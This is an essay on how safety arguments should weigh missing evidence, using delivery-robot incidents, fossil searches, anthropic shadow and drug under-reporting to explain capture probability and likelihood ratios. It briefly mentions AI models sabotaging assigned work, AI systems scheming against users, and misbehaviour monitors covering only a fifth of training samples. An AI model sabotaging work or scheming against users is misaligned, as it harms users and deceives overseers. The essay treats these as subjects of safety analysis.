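# How safety arguments should treat evidence that was never collected

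## Safety arguments and the ways evidence can be missing

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and from evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways, oil platforms and medical devices, and since about 2024 researchers and developers have been adapting the idea to AI. Much of the evidence in these documents is the absence of something, such as accidents in service, failures in bench tests or harmful output from a language model. The strength of that evidence depends on the reason for the absence. A fleet of vehicles may have no recorded injuries because none occurred or because nobody was recording them.

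### What a safety case contains

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Other industries adopted it, often after a disaster. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 among the events that led to safety cases. Older regulation mostly set rules for designers to follow. With a safety case, the developer must explain why the system is safe, and the reviewer assumes it is unsafe until the explanation is convincing.

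*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, evidence, an argument and a stated setting. The objective must be a claim about an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". "We tested the system with the best available methods" does not qualify, because a developer can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous product. The evidence can include test results, field records and expert reviews. The argument gives the reasons for thinking that this evidence supports the claim. The developer promises nothing outside the stated setting.

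Hawkins works through a small example, a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and each term in it needs a definition. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The pump's hazard log has three entries (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection), so the top claim rests on three smaller claims, one for each hazard. The engineers keep splitting these claims until a test result or a record can directly support each one.

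Suppose the evidence for the infection claim is that hospitals have reported no infections. Inferring "few infections" from "no reports" requires an argument about hospitals and their reporting as well as about pumps. Safety engineers call a gap in knowledge at such a step an assurance deficit, and they call a stated reason why the step might fail a defeater.

A risk assessment is different from a safety case, though people often confuse the two. It examines what could go wrong, how probable it is and how bad it would be. A hazard is usually defined as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. For the insulin pump, the risk assessment identifies the three hazards and estimates the risk from each, while the safety case argues that patients can use the pump, given what the makers did about those hazards. Feakins and colleagues want the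 assessment to underpin the safety case and to continue for as long as the system is in use. But the two have different aims. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum set of evidence that makes a credible argument, and even a perfect safety case would not explore every path to harm.

The AI company Anthropic used the title "risk report" when it wrote up the danger that its models might sabotage the work people give them. It chose that title to make clear that it was not arguing, as a safety case would have to, that it had reached a particular level of risk fixed in advance.

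The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, traced the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe, and the deeper causes to design flaws thirty years old. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, but it missed the key dangers. One reason, according to the passage of the review that appears in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, was that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They had decided it was safe from its service record before anyone began the analysis.

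Safety arguments in AI often rely on the absence of observed problems, some more reasonably than others. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for advanced AI tend to call a system safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it at deployment. They point out that nobody certifies an aircraft engine merely because the test planes did not crash; the confidence comes from engineering decisions made throughout the process. METR (2026), an evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion had the model not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. It is sensible to take that record into account, but how much weight it deserves depends on who would have noticed an incident, and how.

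### Four situations behind "no evidence of harm"

*EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (Braithwaite, 2020), a physician's complaint about evidence-based medicine, calls the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" "ambiguous while seeming precise". Braithwaite found the phrase 3,055 times in MEDLINE, the index of medical papers. It can mean that researchers have proved a treatment to have no benefit, that the research is inconclusive, or that nobody has done any. For example, there is no evidence, in this last sense, that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths. In a passage that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander similarly complains that science journalists use one phrase for both "we haven't checked yet" and firm disproof.

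Safety arguments need to distinguish more kinds of missing evidence, because harm can also go unrecorded and people can hide what they find. The statement "There is no evidence of harm" can describe four situations.

Someone may have looked and found nothing, as when a hospital examines every patient who uses the insulin pump and sees no infections. This is a result like any other, and its value depends on how good the examination was, which other people can study.

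Harm may have happened without being recorded. In spring 2026, a delivery robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind on a Philadelphia street corner and left a scratch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) describes the attempt to report it, which took about ten phone calls and half a day. Uber support did not seem to know that the robots were in the city, and the state's consumer protection bureau passed the complaint to a parking authority that does not regulate them. The bump was eventually reported to the state transport department because Pennsylvania requires the companies to report incidents within 24 hours. It was the first such report in the state. Gordon-Washington suspects that most people would have given up, and it is not known how many did.

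Evidence can also be missing because nobody looked for it. No national figure is available for how many people delivery robots have injured in the United States. When the Inquirer asked for one, the Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested trying the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which answered that a sidewalk robot is not a motor vehicle and referred the matter to state and local authorities. Even when someone does look, the search may cover only part of the data. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of the samples in the training runs behind two reported cases of AI misbehaviour, so a report of "nothing further found" would have applied only to that 20 percent.

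Finally, someone may have looked and then withheld or discarded the result. PreventionWeb's summary of the European Environment Agency's historical studies of ignored warnings describes companies that hid or disregarded evidence of risk to protect short-term profits. People can also discard evidence without being dishonest. On the eve of the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers and managers considered the flights with damaged seals but left out the flights with undamaged ones.

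Missing evidence looks the same in all four situations, so readers of the finished safety case can't tell which one applies unless its author says so, and authors often don't. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that many AI safety cases omit how much their evidence covers and how independent it is.

Missing evidence is hardest to handle when nobody looked for it. A reviewer who doubts a search can test it, for instance by planting a known fault and seeing whether the searchers find it. Unrecorded harm leaves traces outside the official record, in hospital files, insurance claims or the memories of people who got hurt. An auditor, a court or a disaffected employee may reveal a withheld result. Concealment is usually morally worse than not looking, and it sets an opponent against the reviewer, but a person who hides a result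 has a reason to hide it, and that reason is a clue to the result. When nobody looked, there is no result to recover, and the evidence would be missing whether the system was harmless or lethal. The reviewer can reason only from why nobody looked. The search may have been expensive, it may have fallen between two agencies, or it may have occurred to no one. Somebody may also have preferred not to know. These explanations support very different conclusions about the danger, and they are hard to tell apart from outside.

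### Incidents, exposure and rates

A zero in a safety record is more informative than a blank only if the reviewer knows what the record counts. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that a city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, that standing passengers fell, and that the transport company said up to nine people were hurt. The robot touched none of them, so an operator who counts only the people its robots strike would record zero injuries for that evening. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, attributed all nine to the robot.

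*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several official definitions, which differ on this and other points. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", which covers the bus passengers. The European Union's AI Act uses the same wording but counts harm to people's health only if it is death or serious harm, so bruises would not qualify. Neither definition includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, does include them. So does the workplace standard ISO 45001, which treats a near miss as one type of incident. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, follows the standard on this.

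In the plainest usage, an incident is an event in which the system directly or indirectly causes the harm that the safety claim is about, and a near miss is an event that could have caused that harm but did not. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than injuries and often have the same causes. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

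Even with a definition, people disagree about particular events. A Chicago man said he tripped over a robot while running for a bus and needed stitches. The robot's operator replied that the man had walked away without a visible mark, though it later processed a claim on his behalf.

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. It may be measured in operating hours, miles, demands on a safety device or test prompts to a language model. If the incident is a robot running into a pedestrian, the hours the robot spends charging do not count as exposure. The observed rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, so three injuries in 60,000 hours make an observed rate of one per 20,000 hours. A safety claim is about the underlying rate, which is the rate the system would show over a very long run. The two rates can differ a good deal when incidents are rare.

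The same events can seem rare or frequent depending on the choice of exposure. In March 2026, robots from two companies, Coco and Serve, shattered two Chicago bus shelters within a week. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprinted Chicago Tribune story, reports both sides' figures. Coco's head of safety called its crash the first of its kind in more than one million miles of deliveries. A city alderman said that "two in seven days is not great". Neither figure is false, but the company measured its own robots' crashes everywhere against distance, while the alderman measured both companies' crashes in one city against time.

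Numerators need the same care. The two companies reported a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, while a residents' petition against the robots has gathered more than 1,000 entries in its "incidents" field. The companies' permits require them to report injuries, according to CBS News, but a resident can write to the petition about a blocked doorway, so the difference between the counts doesn't show that the companies hid a thousand injuries.

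### Odds and likelihood ratios

The remaining terms describe how an observation should change a belief. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in ten is odds of 1 to 9. Prior odds are the odds before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. A simple rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, connects them:

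posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one robot in ten has worn brakes, and a warning light comes on in 80 percent of those robots but also, by mistake, in 10 percent of the robots with sound brakes. If a robot's light is on, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8, so the prior odds of 1 to 9 that its brakes are worn become posterior odds of 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 percent. Counting robots gives the same answer. In a hundred robots, the light comes on in 8 of the 10 with worn brakes and 9 of the 90 with sound ones, so 8 of the 17 robots with the light on have worn brakes. An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it looks.

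### The example of the delivery-robot fleet

In an invented example, a company runs a fleet of delivery robots from 100 depots. In an incident return, a depot reports how many hours its robots operated and how many injuries it recorded. Eighty depots have filed returns, which together cover 1,000,000 operating hours and contain no recorded injuries. The other twenty have filed nothing. The company claims that the fleet is safe.

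The claim covers 100 depots, but the returns come from 80. We do not yet know how many hours the other 20 operated, why they filed nothing, or how any depot would learn of an injury several streets away. The 80 depots reported no injuries, which could mean that their staff looked properly and found none, or that injuries happened and were never recorded on the form. At the other 20, a manager may have had no system for collecting reports, or may have had a completed return and decided not to send it.

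## When the absence of incidents counts as evidence

The 80 depots that filed returns recorded no injuries in 1,000,000 hours. Someone who distrusts the company might reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, used this motto in June 2002, after United Nations inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, notes that the motto is also common in criminology and archaeology. It can be proved false as a general rule in a few lines. But in many real disputes the person who quotes it is nearly right, because the evidence would probably have been missing even if there had been something to find.

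### Why a clean record must count for something

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the fleet is dangerous, and that a recorded injury would raise this to 60 percent. Before the reviewer opens the returns, there are two possibilities: they contain at least one injury, or they contain none. The 10 percent has to be the average of what the reviewer would believe in each case, weighted by how probable each case is. With a vertical bar meaning "given", that is:

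P(danger) = P(injury recorded) × P(danger | injury recorded) + P(none recorded) × P(danger | none recorded)

If one of the two numbers in an average is above 10 percent, the other must be below it. So if a recorded injury would make danger more probable, a clean record, meaning one that shows no incident over a stated exposure, must make it less probable. Rearranging the equation gives the size of the change:

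fall after a clean record = rise after a recorded injury × P(injury recorded) ÷ P(none recorded)

In the example, finding an injury in the returns would raise the probability of danger by 50 percentage points, from 10 to 60 percent. If the reviewer expected a 10 percent chance of finding one, a clean record lowers the probability of danger to 4.4 percent. If the reviewer expected a 1 percent chance, a clean record lowers it only to 9.5 percent.

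*Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) uses the name "risk principle" for a result closely related to this one, that an experiment can confirm a hypothesis only if it could also disconfirm it. A company cannot claim that a year without injuries supports its case unless a year with injuries would have weakened it. The principle also applies to pessimistic claims, such as Earl Warren's in 1942 that the absence of sabotage was a sign of sabotage to come.

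### The delivery-robot fleet

The fleet's injury rate might be 5 per million hours or 0.5 per million hours. If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none when you expect *m* of them is e^−m. Over a million hours, the fleet would have a clean record with probability e^−5, or 0.7 percent, at the higher rate and e^−0.5, or 61 percent, at the lower rate. A clean record therefore favours the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1.

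That calculation assumes that the depots record every injury. An incident's capture probability is the chance that it would appear in the cited record if it happened. If the depots record one injury in ten, the expected number of recorded injuries drops to 0.5 for the dangerous fleet and 0.05 for the safer one, so both fleets will usually have clean records.

| Share of injuries recorded | Chance of a clean record at 5 per million hours | Chance of a clean record at 0.5 per million hours | Likelihood ratio for the safer rate |
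|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 61% | 90 |
| Half | 8% | 78% | 9.5 |
| One in ten | 61% | 95% | 1.6 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The company's 80 returns look identical in all four rows. A reviewer who began with even odds between the two rates would end up 99 percent confident in the safer rate in the first row, 61 percent confident in the third, and still at 50 percent in the fourth.

The ratio falls quickly as more injuries go unrecorded, because the capture probability is in the exponent. Missing half of the injuries reduces the ratio from 90 to its square root, about 9.5. More exposure can make up for poor recording, but not for a complete lack of records. If one injury in ten is recorded, ten million hours would bring the ratio back to 90.

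A ratio of 90 also doesn't show that the true rate is 0.5. The returns fit a fleet that never injures anyone slightly better, by about 1.65 to 1. They fit lower rates better than higher ones all the way down to zero, so the reviewer needs other reasons to decide how low a rate to accept.

### What counts as having looked

In the bottom row of the table, the company never searched, so its forms would have shown no injuries however many people the robots hit. Stephens makes the same point about bear tracks around a cabin. If you look at the snow and see no tracks, you have some evidence that no bear came by. If you stay indoors, you learn nothing, because you would almost certainly see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Likewise, a drug company that never looked for side effects has no evidence that there are none, though its reasons for not looking may be a clue.

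Stephens sets three conditions for absence of evidence to count as evidence of absence. You must be less than certain of the hypothesis beforehand. The evidence you looked for must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. And you must take account of everything else you know.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. Clear snow is now equally likely whether or not a bear came, so it is no longer evidence, even though tracks are still a sign of bears. The fleet could have a similar problem if dangerous depots were also careless with paperwork. Suppose a fleet with the higher injury rate would record one injury in ten, and a fleet with the lower rate would record all of them. Both would then average half a recorded injury per million hours. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and a million clean hours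 would not help tell them apart. If the dangerous fleet's records were even worse, a clean record would slightly favour the higher injury rate. The reviewer therefore needs to know the capture probability in the kind of company that has injuries to record, as well as the industry average.

Stephens says that the argument establishes only the direction in which belief should move, not how far it should move or what to believe once other evidence is considered.

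### Fossils and fishing nets

Philosophers disagree about how far the absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence. Elliott Sober, whose analysis Strevens was answering, used fossils as an example. Two species might share an ancestor or have separate origins. If evolution is gradual and they share an ancestor, an intermediate form must once have lived. If their origins are separate, there may never have been one. Finding a fossil of an intermediate form therefore supports common ancestry, and finding none on an expedition that digs as planned is some evidence against it.

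Sober accepted this but argued that the evidence is often very weak. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the intermediate form certainly existed if ancestry was common and had a one in ten chance of existing if ancestry was separate. Suppose also that an expedition has a 1 percent chance of finding its fossil if the form existed. Finding the fossil is then ten times as probable under common ancestry (1 percent) as under separate ancestry (0.1 percent). Finding nothing has a probability of 99 percent under common ancestry and 99.9 percent under separate ancestry, so the likelihood ratio is 1.009 in favor of separate ancestry, which is too small to change anyone's mind. Sober thinks people who repeat the motto are best understood as meaning that absence is usually only weak evidence.

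If the expedition instead has a 90 percent chance of finding the fossil if it exists, a find still favours common ancestry by ten to one (90 percent against 9), but finding nothing now favours separate ancestry by about nine to one (91 percent against 10). The weight of finding nothing depends heavily on how good the search was, whereas the quality of the search cancels out when the expedition finds something.

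Strevens bases an objection on this difference. The weight of a failed fossil search against common ancestry depends on the probability that the animal lived where its bones would survive, that a fossil formed, and that the diggers chose the right place. Scientists disagree about all of these, so each will calculate a different ratio. Strevens suggests that absence gives people subjective reasons for belief but is not objective evidence, whose weight everyone can agree on. Agreeing on the direction of the evidence is not much use by itself. After a fruitless search, one scientist can conclude that the animal never existed and another that they "have not looked nearly hard enough", and neither can use the result to show that the other is wrong.

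Taken strictly, this view implies that a fruitless search is scientific evidence that a thing doesn't exist only if the search covered every place it could be. Strevens concedes that this is "rather extreme" and may go too far, but it fairly describes how people argue about a clean safety record. The company assumes that its depots capture every injury and claims a ratio of 90. Its critic assumes they capture one in ten and allows 1.6. Both calculate correctly from their assumptions. But the company is better placed than the fossil hunters, because it can often measure its capture probability, for example by comparing the returns with hospital records. Once both sides accept the measurement, they have to accept much the same ratio. The objection is therefore a reason to measure the capture probability rather than to ignore clean records.

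Strevens sets aside two cases as too obvious to argue about: an expedition that has not reported back, and one whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. Neither provides evidence of absence. The 20 depots that filed nothing are like the expedition that has not reported back.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives a version of Sober's fishing net example. Sarah fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Since any smaller fish would have escaped, she can infer little or nothing from her catch about whether the pond has any. An incident form works like this net if it has a box for people the robots hit but none for people who fall while avoiding them. Thomas then supposes that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. The big holes are now good evidence that there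 are no small fish, even though she still couldn't have caught one.

### Arguments from ignorance

Scientists often draw conclusions from negative evidence, as when they judge a drug safe because nobody has found side effects. Logic textbooks have long listed this kind of argument, the "argument from ignorance", as a fallacy. A standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, argue that the strength of such an argument depends on the prior probability of its conclusion and on the test's sensitivity and selectivity, rather than on the argument's form. Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects an effect when there is one, and selectivity is the chance that it comes back clear when there is none. The argument for ghosts is weak because our tests for ghosts are insensitive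 and because ghosts were already improbable.

The same account explains why a positive result is usually more convincing than a negative one. Suppose half of all candidate drugs are toxic, and a test detects 60 percent of the toxic ones (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of the harmless ones (its selectivity). A drug that tests positive then has a 92 percent chance of being toxic, while one that tests negative has only a 70 percent chance of being harmless. Starting from even odds, the positive result is stronger whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Hahn and colleagues say that clinical and psychological tests often meet these conditions. A safety test that rarely raises a false alarm but misses many faults would meet them too.

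They then tested whether people reason this way. In the first experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character ought to be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much larger difference, with arguments from reliable sources averaging 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. An earlier experiment by Oaksford and Hahn had found that people also respond to the amount of evidence, such as whether there were fifty tests or one.

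The second experiment was about how complete a source is, which philosophers call epistemic closure. If a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield, you can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. If the organiser of a staff picnic tells you that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming", how much you learn depends on how many people have replied. You can infer that Smith is coming if everyone has replied, but you learn nothing about him if nobody has.

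Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to rate inferences from a library catalogue, a hospital's notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable, and the pattern of ratings changed with the source. For the library, students gave an average rating of 6.16 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent, but 4.0 to the inference that it was not on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as present. So they did not discount missing information by a fixed amount, and seem to have considered what a catalogue would normally show. The ratings can't establish that the students were right, which is a matter for probability theory, but they suggest that a reviewer who asks how complete an incident log is will be making a familiar kind of judgement.

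Some philosophers say the fallacy lies instead in trying to shift the burden of proof onto the other side. Hahn and colleagues reply that this only labels the bad arguments, because a speaker with strong negative evidence would have met the burden. In a safety case, the developer has to produce the evidence from the start, but that rule doesn't determine how much weight a clean record deserves.

### When the missing thing is an argument

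People also draw conclusions from the lack of a good argument. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, give the example of someone who leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous. They show that this reasoning can be sound, under conditions much like those for bear tracks. The person must be unsure how many good arguments for danger exist. A larger number must make it more probable both that the fan is dangerous and that the person would have found such an argument. Finally, someone who already knew the number must learn nothing more about whether the fan is dangerous from failing to find one.

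Suppose there are either several good arguments that the fan is dangerous or none, with equal probability. If there are several, the chance of danger is 45 percent, and if there are none it is 5 percent, so the starting estimate is 25 percent. Someone who researched the question well enough to have an 80 percent chance of finding an argument, and found none, should lower their estimate to about 12 percent. Someone who gave it a moment's thought, with a 5 percent chance of finding one, should lower theirs only to 24.5 percent. Many claims that "nobody has shown this to be dangerous" come from people who have given the question only a moment's thought.

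The obvious objection is that the same reasoning works in reverse. The same person may also have found no good argument that the fan is safe, and should count that too. Eva and Hartmann accept that this is a strong restriction, and say that people who consider only one side are generally guilty of "selective epistemic vision". They allow exceptions where only one side could have arguments, as some think is true of green goblins. Machines are not an exception, because there can be good arguments that a fan is safe, for instance from the design of its motor. A developer who has no such argument should not be reassured by the critics' lack of arguments.

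Who has been searching, and for how long, also matters. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, applies a similar analysis to scientific theories with no known competitor and concludes that the probability of an undiscovered one depends on factors such as the structure of scientific communities and the age of the theory. By the same reasoning, a lack of published objections to a product means little if the product came out last month and few people outside the company have examined it.

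### Catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them

Some accidents would destroy the people who keep the record. The extreme case is human extinction, which nobody could ever find in their own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that history therefore looks safer than it was. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the region of history that we could not have observed, and apply the idea to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and very large solar flares.

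The simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues has one possible catastrophe. If 200 planets each have a one in two chance of a huge eruption, and their inhabitants have a one in ten chance of surviving it, about 100 planets have no eruption and about 10 of the others still have inhabitants. Only 10 of the 110 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, then have an eruption in their past. The true chance of one in two is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows with the deadliness of the eruption, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to wipe us out "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

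This looks like the depot with no records. The argument is that we were bound to find no extinction in our past, so finding none can't tell us anything. Versions of this argument are still in use. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), a paper on how common intelligent life might be, states that we can't meaningfully deduce from the survival of life on Earth how probable that survival was. It then makes that very deduction, setting the chance of complete annihilation at 0.1 on the grounds that life came through several mass extinctions and "proved rather resilient".

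Thomas argues that the deduction was legitimate. In the count of 200 planets, the danger was known and the question was what survivors would see. Survivors themselves have to infer the danger from what they see, and their own survival is part of the evidence.

Suppose a planet's inhabitants look back on eleven periods and find one eruption. They compare two possible eruption rates, one in two per period and one in eleven, and they know that any eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone.

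- The chance of surviving all eleven periods is 0.14 percent at the high rate and 39 percent at the low rate. Survival favours the low rate by 281 to 1.
- Among survivors, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is 39 percent at the high rate and 9.9 percent at the low rate. This favours the high rate by 3.9 to 1.
- Together, the two facts favour the low rate by 281 ÷ 3.9, or 72 to 1.

The final ratio is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses, with no deaths involved. The inhabitants had a one in ten chance of surviving their one eruption whichever rate is true, so that chance cancels out of the ratio. According to Thomas, Ćirković and colleagues concentrated on the second step and neglected the first.

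Thomas adds a thought experiment about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived whatever happened here. Jill studies Earth's history, sees one generation after another survive, and uncontroversially concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack has the same relevant evidence, so he should conclude the same, even though he could not have observed a different outcome. The depot is different because its form would have been blank however dangerous the robots were, whereas Jack would probably never have been born if fatal eruptions were common.

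This argument assumes that Jack and Jill should match their beliefs to the known chances in the ordinary way, even though the eruptions affect how many people ever exist. That assumption is open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, develops a principle for such cases, but the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on that principle alone. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* works through an example using a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in your world. The example compares worlds where humanity had a 1 percent chance of surviving the cold war with worlds where it had a 90 percent chance. Observers who are alive afterwards should favour the safer worlds by 90 to 1.

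Whether a sample has survivorship bias depends on how someone chose it. In another of Thomas's examples, David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this isn't evidence that the diet is healthy, because David would have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten people at random in their youth and watched them all reach 100, he would have learned a good deal. A reviewer should likewise ask how the robot company chose its 80 depots. If the company picked them this year from those still open, and depots with serious accidents tend to close, their clean records are weaker evidence of safety than if it had chosen the 80 when they opened.

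Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival to bound the annual chance of natural extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance were one in 14,000 or higher, the probability of surviving that long would be at most about one in a million, so they rule out such rates. They also tried to correct for observation selection. In the model where the ability to do science arises by a single chance event, the correction changes the bound by a factor of at most about 1.2. The survival record is uninformative only in models where science needs a long and nearly fixed period of development, which they find implausible. Thomas argues that the correction was unnecessary because it treats our long survival as background when it is part of the evidence, but the dispute makes little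 practical difference to this bound.

The bound covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee about nuclear warfare, biological warfare or man-made climate change. Humans have been exposed to nuclear weapons for only about the last eighty of those 200,000 years.

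## Checking whether an incident would have been recorded

The delivery company's 80 clean returns are strong evidence if its depots record every injury, but weak evidence if they record only one in ten. Before giving the returns any weight, a reviewer has to work out how an injury on the pavement would come to be recorded on the form, and at which steps the report could be lost.

### Six stages between an incident and a database

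*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six stages. If a robot clips a woman's heel and she falls and breaks her wrist, the incident has to pass through all six stages to appear in the database.

1. Detection: someone notices the harm, which is easy with a broken wrist and harder with a sore back a week later.
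2. Attribution: someone recognises that the robot caused it. The woman may think she tripped on the kerb.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives. The robot may overwrite its camera footage after a few days.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition. A list of injured pedestrians would leave out a cyclist.

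Modest losses at each stage can multiply into a large overall loss. If people detect 80 percent of injuries, attribute half of those to the robot, record half of what they attribute and disclose half of what they record, the capture probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1, even if the last two stages lose nothing. This is the fleet's one-in-ten capture probability.

Perfect recording would help more than perfect detection. It would double the capture probability from 10 to 20 percent and raise the likelihood ratio for the safer rate from 1.6 to about 2.5. Perfect detection would raise the capture probability only to 12.5 percent.

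Each figure has to be a share of the incidents that passed the previous stage. Suppose a survey finds that people blame the robot for half of all injuries, and that depots record half of all injuries. These may be the same injuries, because serious ones attract more attention at every stage. Half of all injuries would then pass both stages, but multiplying the two survey figures would give a quarter.

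Some harms are much more likely than others to be recorded. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the best recorded harms are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and their victims speak English and complain. One example is a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Their example of the opposite extreme is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No one person can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

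*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, has the same difficulty with emotional dependence on chatbots and other harms that build up slowly, because they rarely involve a single reportable event. Every incident was reported by a third party, such as a journalist or regulator, and none included a child's own account. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on the social network X for cases of AI systems working against their users, points out that among adults, professional developers, who are best placed to notice a problem, often can't share transcripts because of confidentiality, while less technical users may not realise they have seen anything unusual.

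The same product can therefore have a high capture probability for one harm and a capture probability near zero for another. For example, a year without a reported death may be good evidence about deaths but almost no evidence about dependence.

### What drug side effects show about under-reporting

Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors, nurses and pharmacists to report suspected side effects. Researchers have repeatedly measured how many side effects go unreported by searching much harder among a group of patients and comparing what they find with what was reported.

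*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that gave a numerical estimate of under-reporting. It expressed each estimate as the percentage of side effects found by intensive data collection that nobody had reported to the local, regional or national scheme. The median was 94 percent, so the capture probability in a typical study was about 6 percent. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. Ten reports would imply about 56 reactions if 82 percent went unreported, and 500 if 98 percent did.

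Doctors often fail to report even serious reactions. Five studies in general practice suggested that they report these more often than others, with a median of 80 percent unreported for the more serious reactions and 95 percent for all reactions. But in five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was also 95 percent. In 19 studies that each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85 percent.

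All these percentages depend on how good the intensive search was. The reporting schemes did worse than the figures suggest if the search also missed reactions, and better if it included symptoms that the drug hadn't caused.

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite estimates that 6 to 10 percent of adverse drug reactions get reported. They reviewed 65 studies of the reasons for underreporting and found little change since their 2009 review. Lack of knowledge, including the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, appeared as a reason in 86 percent of the studies, and procrastination or lack of interest in 85 percent. Training sessions increased reporting, but the effect wore off, so a reporting rate measured just after a training campaign may overstate the rate a year later.

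Another common reason, in 46 percent of the studies, was complacency, the belief that any drug on the market must be well tolerated. This is a particular problem for safety arguments because people who believe a product is safe report fewer problems with it, and the lack of reports then seems to confirm that it is safe. The service record of the Nimrod aircraft encouraged a similar belief.

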